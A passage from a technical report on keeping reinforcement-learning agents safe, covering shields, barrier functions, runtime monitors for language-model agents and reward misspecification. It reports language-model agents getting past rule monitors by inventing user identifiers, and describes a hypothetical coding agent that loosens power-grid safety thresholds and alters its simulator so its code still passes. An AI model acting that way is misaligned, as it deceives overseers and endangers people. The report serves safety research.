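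The method of Alshiekh and colleagues finds such lost states in five steps:

1. **Safety automaton.** The program translates the formula "always outside the people zone" into an automaton with a safe state and an error state.
2. **Abstraction.** The designers supply a second automaton that describes which observations can follow which actions. It must include everything the real environment can do and may include more. It needs no probabilities or rewards, and it can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states. Here it consists of the pairs (d, v) and the braking rule.
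3. **Safety game.** The program combines the two automata into a game. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the system picks an action. The system wins if the run never reaches the error state.
4. **Winning region.** The program finds all states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. It starts with every state outside the zone and repeatedly removes those in which every action could lead to the zone or to a removed state. The first round removes (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3). The second removes (3, 3), because braking there leads to (1, 2). The third removes nothing, so the search ends.
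5. **Permitted actions.** In each state, the shield permits the actions that lead to the winning region for every possible next observation.

For the robot, the shield permits an action only from at least this many cells away:

| Speed | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | not possible |

When the robot is 4 cells from the zone and moving at speed 3, it may only brake. A simpler filter that checked only the next cell would let it hold its speed, which would leave it 1 cell from the zone and moving too fast to stop.

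Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation if the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action leaves a nonzero probability of a violation whatever the agent does later.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. An open valve can add up to 2 litres per second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since 94 litres could become 100 before the valve may close again. The game for this tank has 602 states.

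### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. If the policy assigns probabilities to actions, the program sets the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the rest. When the agent is 4 cells away at speed 2, the shield forbids accelerating, so a policy that would accelerate with probability 0.5, hold with 0.3 and brake with 0.2 instead holds with probability 0.6 and brakes with 0.4.

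A post-posed shield checks each action the agent chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This also works for a policy that was trained without a shield. The agent can submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single one, and the shield executes the first safe action on the list.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of changing an action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement substitutes any safe action, such as a random one or the output of a backup controller. Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent chose, which requires a measure of distance between actions. All the methods kept the system safe in tests on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms.

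Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. Computing a shield took at most about two seconds in the experiments for which they report the time. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also tended to learn faster in the grid worlds and the water tank. In Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, but this did not change performance. The grid-world shields used exact models, so those experiments show how a shield affects learning but not how well it works when the model is wrong.

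### What the learner converges to

A learner with a shield faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose states combine those of the environment and the shield. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes therefore converges here too, provided that the learner has access to the shield's state and the shield chooses replacement actions by a fixed rule. For the braking robot, the first condition holds if the learner observes distance and speed.

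The learner converges to the best policy that the shield allows, which may earn less than the best policy overall. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) points out that if an action is permanently blocked in a state, the learner can never try it there. The paper studies restrictions that depend on how the agent reached a state, such as "no two right turns in a row". These may still let the agent try every action in every state, and the paper gives an exact condition under which they preserve the original optimum in a known, deterministic environment. For the delivery robot, losing the original optimum is intended, because the best route without a shield goes through the people zone.

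An overcautious filter can unintentionally keep a robot from doing its task. Krasowski and colleagues note that a verification method may reject safe actions as long as it never accepts an unsafe one. If the filter keeps the robot three cells from the zone and the only detour passes two cells from it, the robot never delivers anything. Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that if the filter is permissive enough, an optimal policy for the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy.

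### When the assumptions fail

The shield's guarantee assumes that the model covers the robot's real dynamics, that the labels are right, and that the robot starts in a state with a safe action.

Suppose oil on the floor makes one attempt to brake fail when the robot is 4 cells from the zone at speed 3. The robot moves to 1 cell away, still at speed 3, and enters the zone at the next step. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the system wins the game if an observation occurs that the abstraction excludes. The shield therefore permits every action after the failed braking, including acceleration. Designers should probably add an emergency stop for this case.

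They can also add the failure to the model. If one attempt to brake may fail, the robot needs 7 cells instead of 4 to stop from speed 3. If every attempt may fail, the winning region contains only states in which the robot stands still, so the shield never lets it start moving.

A shield can fail even with a perfect model of the dynamics if its labels are wrong. Suppose the distance sensor reads one cell too many. When the robot is 3 cells from the zone and moving at speed 2, the sensor reads 4, so the shield lets the robot hold its speed. The robot is then 1 cell away, and the sensor reads 2. The shield makes it brake, but it still rolls into the zone, where the sensor reads 1. Subtracting the largest possible error from each reading restores the guarantee, but designers rarely know that error for a camera classifier that has to recognise people or floor markings. In the Seaquest experiment,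 Alshiekh and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the shield's inputs from the simulator's internal state, while the agent received only screen images.

There may also be no safe action. If somebody extends the zone by one cell while the robot is 4 cells away at speed 3, the robot is then in the lost state (3, 3). In such cases, the shield in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) switches to a default policy. Here that could be full braking, with which the robot would still enter the zone, but more slowly. A person who steps in front of a moving robot creates the same problem. Krasowski and colleagues report that engineers often weaken the requirement and do not count violations that others make inevitable.

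### Probabilistic shields

If any attempt to brake can fail, no moving robot is certain to be safe, but some actions are much safer than others. For example, if each attempt fails with a probability of 1%, a robot that brakes fully from speed 3 ends up in the zone about 3% of the time when it starts 4 cells away, and about 0.04% of the time when it starts 7 cells away.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a model checker to compute the risk of each action, meaning the probability of a violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. In a given state, the shield keeps an action a if

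$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{risk}(a) \le \min_{a'} \mathrm{risk}(a')$$

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows only actions with at most twice the risk of the safest one. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. It never blocks the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available.

Under this rule, a stationary robot never starts moving. Standing still has no risk, so for any δ above 0 the shield permits only actions with zero risk, and setting off always carries a tiny risk that the brakes will keep failing. An absolute limit on risk avoids this problem. With a limit of 0.1%, the robot may hold speed 3 from 10 cells away (a risk of 0.04%) but not from 7 cells away (a risk of 3%). However, an absolute limit may leave some states with no permitted action.

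Both rules limit the risk of each decision, not of a whole run. If the robot takes an extra risk of 0.1% at each of 60 steps, the total probability of a violation is about 5.8%. Limiting the risk of a whole run requires either a method that tracks the risk already taken or a constraint on the policy.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shields in Pac-Man and in a warehouse where a service robot shares narrow corridors with other robots. Shielded agents had fewer violations and performed better than unshielded ones. Leaving rewards out of the safety model made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model, which made model checking practical. The computed risks are exact for the model, but the program estimates the other robots' behaviour from observations, so the risks are wrong if a real robot behaves differently.

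*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the risk of every state and action and uses it to give the learner a list of permitted actions. In a grid world with an opponent, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught.

When designers have no adequate model, the program can learn one during training. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) start the agent with limited knowledge of its own dynamics and permit more actions as observations reduce the uncertainty. They compare this to a trainee helicopter pilot who first lifts off slightly and lands again. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates the shield from new data, and describes how improving the model may require trying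 actions that the current shield forbids. The guarantee is also weakest early in training, when the model is poorest.

### Control barrier functions

Real distances and speeds vary continuously, so a program can't list every state. Control engineers use a function h(s) that is at least 0 in safe states and negative elsewhere. If the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a under action a, then h is a control barrier function if some available action always satisfies

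$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}\,\bigl(f(s) + g(s)\,a\bigr) + \alpha\, h(s) \ge 0$$

for a positive constant α. The first term is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h shrink more and more slowly as it approaches 0, so a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

For a simple robot whose action is its speed towards the zone, h can be the distance z in metres. The condition then becomes a ≤ αz. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second from 4 metres away and at 0.5 from 1 metre away. If the policy asks for 3 metres per second at 4 metres, the filter reduces this to 2. A robot with momentum needs a function that includes its braking distance, such as

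$$h = z - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where b is the strongest braking available. At 3 metres per second and b = 1 metre per second squared, the robot has to be at least 4.5 metres away.

Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, compute the smallest correction to the policy's action with a quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers solve quickly. In each state of a temporal-logic automaton, the conditions that would violate the formula become barriers, so the forbidden regions change as the task progresses. A second term steers the robot towards its next goal, but the barriers take priority when the two conflict.

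This guarantee requires known dynamics of the form above. The program also limits the size of the corrections, so it may find no action that satisfies every barrier. A real controller updates its commands at intervals. If the robot moves at 3 metres per second and the controller updates ten times per second, the robot travels 30 centimetres between updates, so the designers need an extra margin.

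In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) avoid the need for explicit equations in some cases by querying a simulator instead. They train a neural network as a barrier certificate, a related function whose value separates starting states from unsafe ones. The method works for monotone systems, where raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. The braking robot is monotone if its position is measured towards the zone, since a robot that is further ahead, faster or accelerating more never ends up further back. The paper certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. If the algorithm finishes successfully, the certificate proves safety, but only for the simulated system.

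### What the agent learns under a filter

When a filter overrides an action, the training program has to decide which action gets the credit. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options. Suppose the robot is 4 cells away at speed 3, the policy proposes to hold its speed, the shield brakes, and the rest of the run has a return of 0.6. With a penalty of 0.1 for an override, the learner records:

| Option | Return for "hold" | Return for "brake" |
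|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.6 | – |
| Proposed action with penalty | 0.5 | – |
| Executed action | – | 0.6 |
| Both actions, with penalty | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Under the first option, the learner has no reason to prefer braking, because holding the speed seems to work just as well. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the shield stays on. Without the shield, the robot would enter the zone. Under the third option, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends, the learner learns the value of braking but gets no data on holding the speed, so a neural network would have to estimate the value of holding the speed from other states.

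A penalty discourages the agent from proposing unsafe actions, but only in situations that occurred in training. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to remain active. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supports this with experiments on the game Snake, in which agents trained under a shield without feedback on blocked actions did not learn the safety rule.

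The evidence on whether penalties improve performance is mixed. They helped in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, and negative feedback on blocked actions helped slightly in Snake. But in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only agent that found the best path had no penalty and submitted rankings of three actions.

Shielding can also affect a reward learned from human comparisons. If all video clips come from shielded runs, no clip shows the robot in the people zone, so labellers can never reject one that does. The reward model may then give high scores inside the zone. This does no harm while the shield works, but the reward provides no backup if the shield fails.

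### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Agents based on language models act mainly by calling tools, such as a customer database or a payment system. A filter can check each call against temporal rules, for example "authenticate the customer before reading account data". In their 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues consider this kind of runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on such agents. They compare the overhead of six systems, but only one has a reported figure, a few milliseconds per rule.

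As with robots, it matters what the filter does after it blocks an action. Plain blocking can leave an agent repeating forbidden attempts without finishing the task. One system instead checks temporal rules while the model is still generating a tool call and steers it to a compliant alternative. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and measured task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%.

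These filters usually have no equivalent of the winning region. Computing one would require a model of how users, websites and databases respond to every action, so the monitors check only the next action or a few steps ahead. A monitor that looked one step ahead would let the braking robot hold speed 3 from 4 cells away. Some tools analyse whole workflows before they run, but only if the workflow is finite and fixed in advance. Most deployed agents decide what to do as they go.

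Labels are a weak point here too. In the experiment described earlier, agents got around the filter mainly by inventing user identifiers to pass authentication checks. A rule about the order of calls can't prevent this unless the monitor can tell whether an identifier is genuine. Dantas and colleagues propose checking identifiers against trusted records. None of the systems they reviewed does this.

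Probabilistic monitors use earlier runs to estimate the chance of a future violation. One reduced household agents' unsafe behaviour by about 65%, while the agents still completed 80% of tasks. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to most of the main claims in this field, including the claim of 100% compliance, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

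## Why a reward can pass every structural check and still reward the wrong thing

Designers can give the warehouse robot a reward within fixed limits, a formula that withholds reward from runs that break the rules, and a shield. Even with all three, the robot can learn to make the worst deliveries the rules allow, because a reward that favours bad deliveries can pass the same checks as one that favours good ones.

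### Reversing a reward without failing a check

Take the strict reward machine from earlier, which gives nothing to a run that violates the formula and uses a neural network to score the quality q of a legal delivery between 0.5 and 1. To keep speed out of the comparison, suppose the robot receives this score at a fixed final step H. Now replace q with 1.5 − q:

| Run | Satisfies the formula | Original reward | Reversed reward |
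|---|---|---|---|
| Places the parcel gently | Yes | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Throws the parcel onto the shelf | Yes | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Crosses the people zone and delivers | No | 0 | 0 |
| Stands still | No | 0 | 0 |

The reversed reward passes every check that the original passes:

1. If q lies between 0.5 and 1, so does 1.5 − q. More generally, if r lies between 0 and B, so does B − r.
2. Between any two inputs, q and 1.5 − q change by the same amount in opposite directions, so they have the same Lipschitz constant.
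3. Runs that violate the formula still get 0, and runs that satisfy it still get at least 0.5.
4. The shield doesn't depend on the reward, so it permits the same actions.

But the ranking of legal deliveries is now the opposite. If p(π) is the probability that policy π satisfies the formula, its expected return under the reversed reward is

$$J'(\pi) = 1.5\,\gamma^H p(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The two rewards rank policies with the same p(π) in opposite orders. If passing the checks proved that a reward was semantically correct, both rewards would be correct, which is impossible unless people have no preference between legal deliveries. This example was constructed for this report using only elementary algebra and is not a published theorem.

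The two networks also look almost the same. If the original ends with 0.5 + 0.5σ(z), the reversed one ends with 0.5 + 0.5σ(−z), so they differ only in the sign of the last layer's weights and bias.

Any theorem that relies only on the checked properties holds for both rewards. For example, an optimal policy for either reward satisfies the formula at least half as often as any policy can, because a satisfying run earns between 0.5 and 1. This guarantee covers only the formula, so it also holds for a robot that throws parcels.

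Nobody would train the fully reversed reward on purpose. Real errors probably reverse only part of the ranking, such as for fragile parcels that rarely appear in the data. The checks miss these errors too.

### Checks that exclude the reversal

Some structural checks can distinguish q from 1.5 − q. Suppose the designers require that the reward never fall when the robot keeps farther from people, with everything else fixed. If q rises with distance anywhere, 1.5 − q falls there and fails this monotonicity check. The check works because the designers have specified a small part of the intended reward, that more distance is better.

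Requiring a delivery robot's reward to rise with distance from people fixes the direction for that feature only. Let c be the distance from people and g the gentleness of the delivery, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rewards 0.5 + 0.25c + 0.25g and 0.5 + 0.25c + 0.25(1 − g) both rise with c, but the second favours rough handling. Requiring the reward to rise with g as well excludes the second reward but doesn't set how much each feature counts. With 0.5 + 0.01c + 0.49g, which meets both requirements, the robot would pass very close to people to make a delivery slightly gentler.

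Designers can also let the formula state the whole task and give a reward of 1 to every run that satisfies it. These runs then all receive the same reward, so there is no ranking among them to reverse, but the robot has no reason to be gentle unless the formula requires it. Adding "the parcel is undamaged" to the formula requires a labelling function that recognises damage. If a programmer accidentally swaps the labels "damaged" and "undamaged", every transition of the reward machine stays the same, and the robot earns its reward by breaking parcels. The auditor therefore has to check whether the formula and its labels describe the intended task, instead of checking this for the reward.

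### What preference data can settle

Human comparisons provide evidence that the structural checks lack. In the earlier example of two ten-step clips with totals of 7 and 5, the reward model gives a probability of 0.88 that a person picks the first clip. If each step's reward r becomes 1 − r, the totals become 3 and 5, and the probability falls to 0.12. Each time a person picks the first clip, that choice is therefore evidence of about 7.4 to 1 for the original reward over the reversed one. Ten such choices give almost 500 million to 1, so even a small data set would be enough to rule out a complete reversal.

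This evidence depends on an assumption about how people choose. A labeller who always picked the clip she liked less would give the same answers as an ordinary labeller with the opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine this problem for rewards inferred from behaviour, where the learner needs a model of how preferences lead to actions. They argue that this model will never be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Learning the model from the same data doesn't solve the problem. They cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a program that learns the model and the preferences together, and selects the simplest combination, always has degenerate solutions.

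Even with unlimited data and a correct model of people, several rewards may fit equally well. This is called partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave open when there are finitely many states and actions:

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
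|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry choices between all possible stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Bradley–Terry choices between complete runs | Rewards for unreachable transitions, and some potential shaping |
| Error-free choices between stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |
| Demonstrations in which better actions are exponentially more likely | How an action's reward depends on its result, and potential shaping |

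Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. It doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Choices with errors can reveal more than choices without them, because the frequency of errors shows how much better one option is than another. Suppose people always rank an excellent delivery above an ordinary one, and an ordinary one above a failure. Scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 fit this order, and so do 1, 0.4 and 0. A risky manoeuvre that leads to an excellent delivery half the time and to failure otherwise is worth 0.5, which is worse than an ordinary delivery under the first scores and better under the second.

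In a fixed environment, most of the other ambiguity is harmless, because all the remaining rewards lead to the same optimal policies. The ambiguity matters more when the environment changes. Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations in a warehouse where it crosses a door sill smoothly 90% of the time and drops the parcel the other 10%. The intended rewards are 1 for a smooth crossing and 0 for a drop, which average 0.9. Rewards of 0.89 for a smooth crossing and 0.99 for a drop have the same average, so the demonstrations can't rule them out. If the robot learns these rewards and wear then raises the chance of a drop to 50%, the intended average falls to 0.5, while the learned average rises to 0.94.

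A global bound does not remove this problem, because both versions of the reward lie between 0 and 1. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that without a bound, the learned reward can have any average value for each action whose outcome probabilities have changed. Comparisons of clips avoid this ambiguity because the person can see the parcel fall, but they provide no evidence about events that were impossible in the old warehouse and can happen in the new one.

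A Lipschitz bound can extend the evidence from the data to nearby states. Suppose the learned score is within 0.05 of the intended score in some state, and neither changes by more than 0.5 per metre. Ten centimetres away, the learned score is at most 0.15 off. At 45 centimetres, it could be off by 0.5, the full width of the range from 0.5 to 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The structural guarantee supports semantic correctness near the data, but only if the intended reward is equally smooth, which the auditor can't verify.

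### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In a simulation, researchers can write down the intended reward and measure how far a learned reward is from it. Comparing the raw numbers is misleading. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that if ε is tiny, the rewards εr and −εr are almost equal as numbers but rank policies in opposite orders. Their method, Standardised Reward Comparison, has three steps:

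1. Remove differences that never affect the ranking of policies. One way is to replace the reward for action a in state s with the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s) over the possible next states s′, where V is the expected return under a fixed policy, such as acting at random.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that multiplying the reward by a positive constant makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

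*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that, when the distance is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a value near 0 means that the two rewards rank policies in about the same order, and a value near 1 means that they rank them in about the opposite order. Almost all rewards are about 0.5 away from any given reward. Replacing r with B − r everywhere gives a distance of 1, because the first step of the calculation removes the constant B and leaves only the change of sign.

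Reversing the reward only on legal runs gives a smaller distance. If the robot's task is a single choice between placing the parcel gently, throwing it and crossing the zone, the original rewards are 0.95, 0.60 and 0, the reversed ones are 0.55, 0.90 and 0, and the distance between them is 0.375. The two rewards are more alike than most pairs because both rank crossing the zone worst. A robot trained on the reversed reward still throws the parcel and loses 0.35 of a possible 0.95 under the original reward. The formula limits the damage if the original reward accurately reflects how bad throwing is, but the damage may be much larger if a thrown parcel can injure someone.

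Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also relate the distance to regret, which is the intended reward lost when training replaces one policy with another that the proxy rates at least as highly. They prove that the largest possible regret, as a share of the intended reward's range over all policies, is at least one positive constant times the distance and at most another. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and the constants depend on the environment.

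In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two older measures. Estimates of the distance are rougher in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimates ranked four altered rewards in the expected order. But for a reward that differed only by potential shaping, the estimated distance was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, when the true distance was 0.

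A small STARC distance between the learned reward and the intended one would be evidence of semantic correctness. Researchers can use this distance to test learning methods on tasks where they know the intended reward. But an auditor of the real robot can't compute it, because nobody has written down the intended reward.

### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the intended reward a proxy must contain if a very capable agent maximises it. In their model, the intended reward r* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

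They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's wishes is useless but fairly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over. V₀ is the best expected intended reward of such a policy. A capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward, such as the output of an untrained reward model, could do far more damage because it might rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. The best expected result from such an agent is V̄, with standard deviation σ̄. They assume that V̄ is not negative, and they have in mind cases where it is close to 0 and far below V₀.

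An expected result below a threshold V†, set between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, counts as catastrophic. The main theorem states that a proxy r̂ that avoids this must satisfy

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

Here I is the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the intended reward, and D is the KL divergence, also in bits, between two coins with these probabilities of heads. For each outcome, the highest probability with which an agent could bring it about is averaged over possible environments, and p is the largest of these averages.

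The factor 1/p arises because the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, since any one of them may be impossible to reach in the actual environment. For example, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Each answer to a comparison provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons. The largest data set that Aouad and colleagues used had 300,000.

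Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a coding agent, where specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. But D grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are, so it would reach terabytes only if the probability of a random outcome being safe were less than one in 2 to the power of a trillion. That may be reasonable if an outcome is a complete record of what the agent will observe, since almost all such records are noise. It is much less plausible for coarser descriptions of what happened.

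The theorem puts no condition on the proxy's range, so bounding the proxy between 0 and 1 does not reduce the information it needs. A proxy with enough information can still be unsafe. For example, −r* contains complete information about r*, but Marklund and colleagues expect an agent that maximises −r* to do far worse than one that maximises an arbitrary reward.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The first theorem assumes that the intended rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that people dislike one broken parcel gives no information about whether they dislike another. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Real preferences probably fall between these two cases, with many partial similarities that a reward model can learn. Both theorems also assume that the intended reward is independent of what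 the environment makes possible. This is doubtful for a warehouse, which people have arranged so that most of what a robot can do there is harmless. Finally, the theorems assume that the designers fix the proxy in advance. Marklund and colleagues think continued feedback during operation is a promising way around the problem.

Another way is to limit the agent's capability. They prove that for any positive amount of information, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets an agent do better than V₀. This requires a strong enough KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and some of those policies must sometimes be better than others. The theorem doesn't specify how strong the penalty must be. The result fits the earlier best-of-n example, in which choosing among 8 candidates raised the intended reward and choosing among 256 lowered it.

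### When a shield limits the possible outcomes

Marklund and colleagues don't analyse shields, and their theorem doesn't apply directly to a system that has one. If a shield permitted only acceptable outcomes, even a proxy with no information about the intended reward could not cause a catastrophe. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the designers used information about what people want to build the shield, which makes the set of possible outcomes depend on the intended reward.

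How well a shield protects depends on how many of the possible harms its rules cover. For a slow robot that carries light parcels, a few rules may cover the most serious ones. Marklund and colleagues describe a harder case, a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy reward favors fewer outages and code that passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes.

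A filter could forbid changes to the simulator and the thresholds. However, Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually fix a particular failure in a reward once they identify it, but can't list every possible failure in advance. The same seems true of a list of forbidden actions. A short list of permitted actions is safer, but it limits what the agent can achieve. Either way, the reversal argument still applies to whatever behaviour the filter permits.

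### Proofs about models and the world they describe

People debated the limits of such proofs long before reward learning. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that proving the station's software correct would probably not have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, and people write both from the same model of the world. If the designers didn't think of the moon, it is missing from the program, the specification and the proof.

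Smith proposes calling a proof that a program meets its specification a proof of "relative consistency" instead of correctness. In his example, a programmer specifies that a program must split a number C into A and B with A × B = C, and proves that the program does so. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The programmer then adds that neither number may be 1, and a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification. The proofs are valid, but the specification still allows answers the programmer didn't intend.

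The shield's proof has the same limit. It relates the robot's actions to a model of distances and speeds, but it can't show that the marked zone covers every place where people stand. Smith still considers such proofs useful, because trying to write one forces people to make their model explicit and often uncovers mistakes. He also thinks models work better in orderly domains, such as warehouse inventories, than in situations that depend on people's decisions. The robot's warehouse contains both. Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert quoted by the blogger egdaylight, later went further and wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

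The same dispute arises in current AI over the proposal for guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues, which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. According to *The Cognitive Revolution's Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with two of the paper's authors, the verifier would check the actions an AI proposes against the world model's predictions. This resembles a shield, but the world model would have to cover far more than a robot's braking distance.

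The reversal argument is less damaging to this proposal than to claims about learned rewards, because the specification only has to separate acceptable effects from unacceptable ones. If it excludes every serious harm, a system with a reversed reward would be useless but safe. It is difficult to write such a specification and to build a world model accurate enough to predict when an action would violate it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the approach as a priority but describes such world models as still challenging to construct.

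The proposal already allows for part of Smith's criticism, since it offers guarantees only relative to a model. Supporters add that these guarantees can be probabilistic and that the assumptions are explicit, so others can examine them. They consider testing inadequate for very powerful systems because it shows only how a system behaves in the situations tested. Smith, by contrast, writes that a proof can at best supplement testing a system in its real setting, but he acknowledges that some systems, such as missile defence, can never be tested that way.

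Both sides can therefore agree that a proof doesn't show that its own model is accurate. They disagree about whether people can build good enough models for the situations in which powerful AI systems will act. Engineers can measure a robot's stopping distances on the actual floor and correct their model of its brakes, but no comparable measurement exists for a specification meant to cover every serious harm.

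## How specifications go wrong in practice

A robot's training reward depends on four steps. Someone turns an intention into a formula, a reviewer reads and approves the formula, a labelling function decides from camera images which propositions hold, and a program turns the labels into a reward. Each step can change the intended meaning while leaving every structural property intact. Researchers have measured errors at every step, and checks can catch most of them.

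### People misread formulas

Engineers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can read it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. None included an experiment in which anyone except its authors interpreted the specifications.

They then ran such an experiment with 62 adults from the general public and formal methods research groups. Each participant saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to avoid the stationary red players and bring a flag home. The participant chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan that satisfies it loses. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

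The average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Most people leaned towards that answer, giving it more often than not even for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they had found one winning plan. An auditor with the same habit would read "eventually delivered", picture the robot taking the detour, and approve a formula that also allows the route through the people zone.

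Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little; its rank correlation with score was 0.28. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Unfamiliar symbols can't explain all the errors, because accuracy was not significantly better when participants saw the specification as indented English or as a decision tree. The participants were new to this task, though, and engineers who review the same kind of robot for years may do better.

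Ben Greenman and colleagues studied students in an applied logic course and researchers, all of whom already knew LTL. According to Siu and colleagues, who re-analysed some of the data, these participants had common misconceptions about "eventually" and "until". They also ignored "always" or "eventually" in some formulas and added them by accident in others. They usually translated LTL into English well, but showed many misconceptions when translating in the other direction.

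The word "until" shows how English can mislead. "Wait in the loading bay until the parcel is on board" suggests that the robot leaves after loading, but the formula "in the bay U loaded" lets it stay there forever. A run in which nobody ever loads the parcel also violates the formula, although a robot that waits forever has arguably followed the English instruction.

Greenman's participants also judged whether single traces satisfied a formula. They did better than the capture-the-flag players, partly because they chose between two answers instead of three, but in one round their accuracy on traces that violated the formula was not significantly above 50%.

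A reviewer can avoid much of this difficulty by judging contrasting example traces, as the teacher does in Roy and Huang's method for learning formulas. For example, the reviewer could tell the robot's full formula from one that omits "always outside the people zone" by judging a delivery through the zone, which requires no knowledge of logic. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to a specification and letting people choose between several specifications, but they did not test either idea. Judging contrasting traces reveals only differences between formulas that someone thought to compare.

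### Language models write valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Designers can also let a language model write the formula. Fang, Jin and colleagues, in *RESTL*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to translate English requirements into signal temporal logic. They tested it on two data sets, one generated from a grammar (DeepSTL) and one written largely by GPT-4 and checked by people (STL-DivEn). The table gives the percentage of formulas that matched the reference exactly:

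| Translator | STL-DivEn | DeepSTL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version of January 2024) | 47.3 | 22.6 |
| KGST, the best earlier method | 55.9 | 45.4 |
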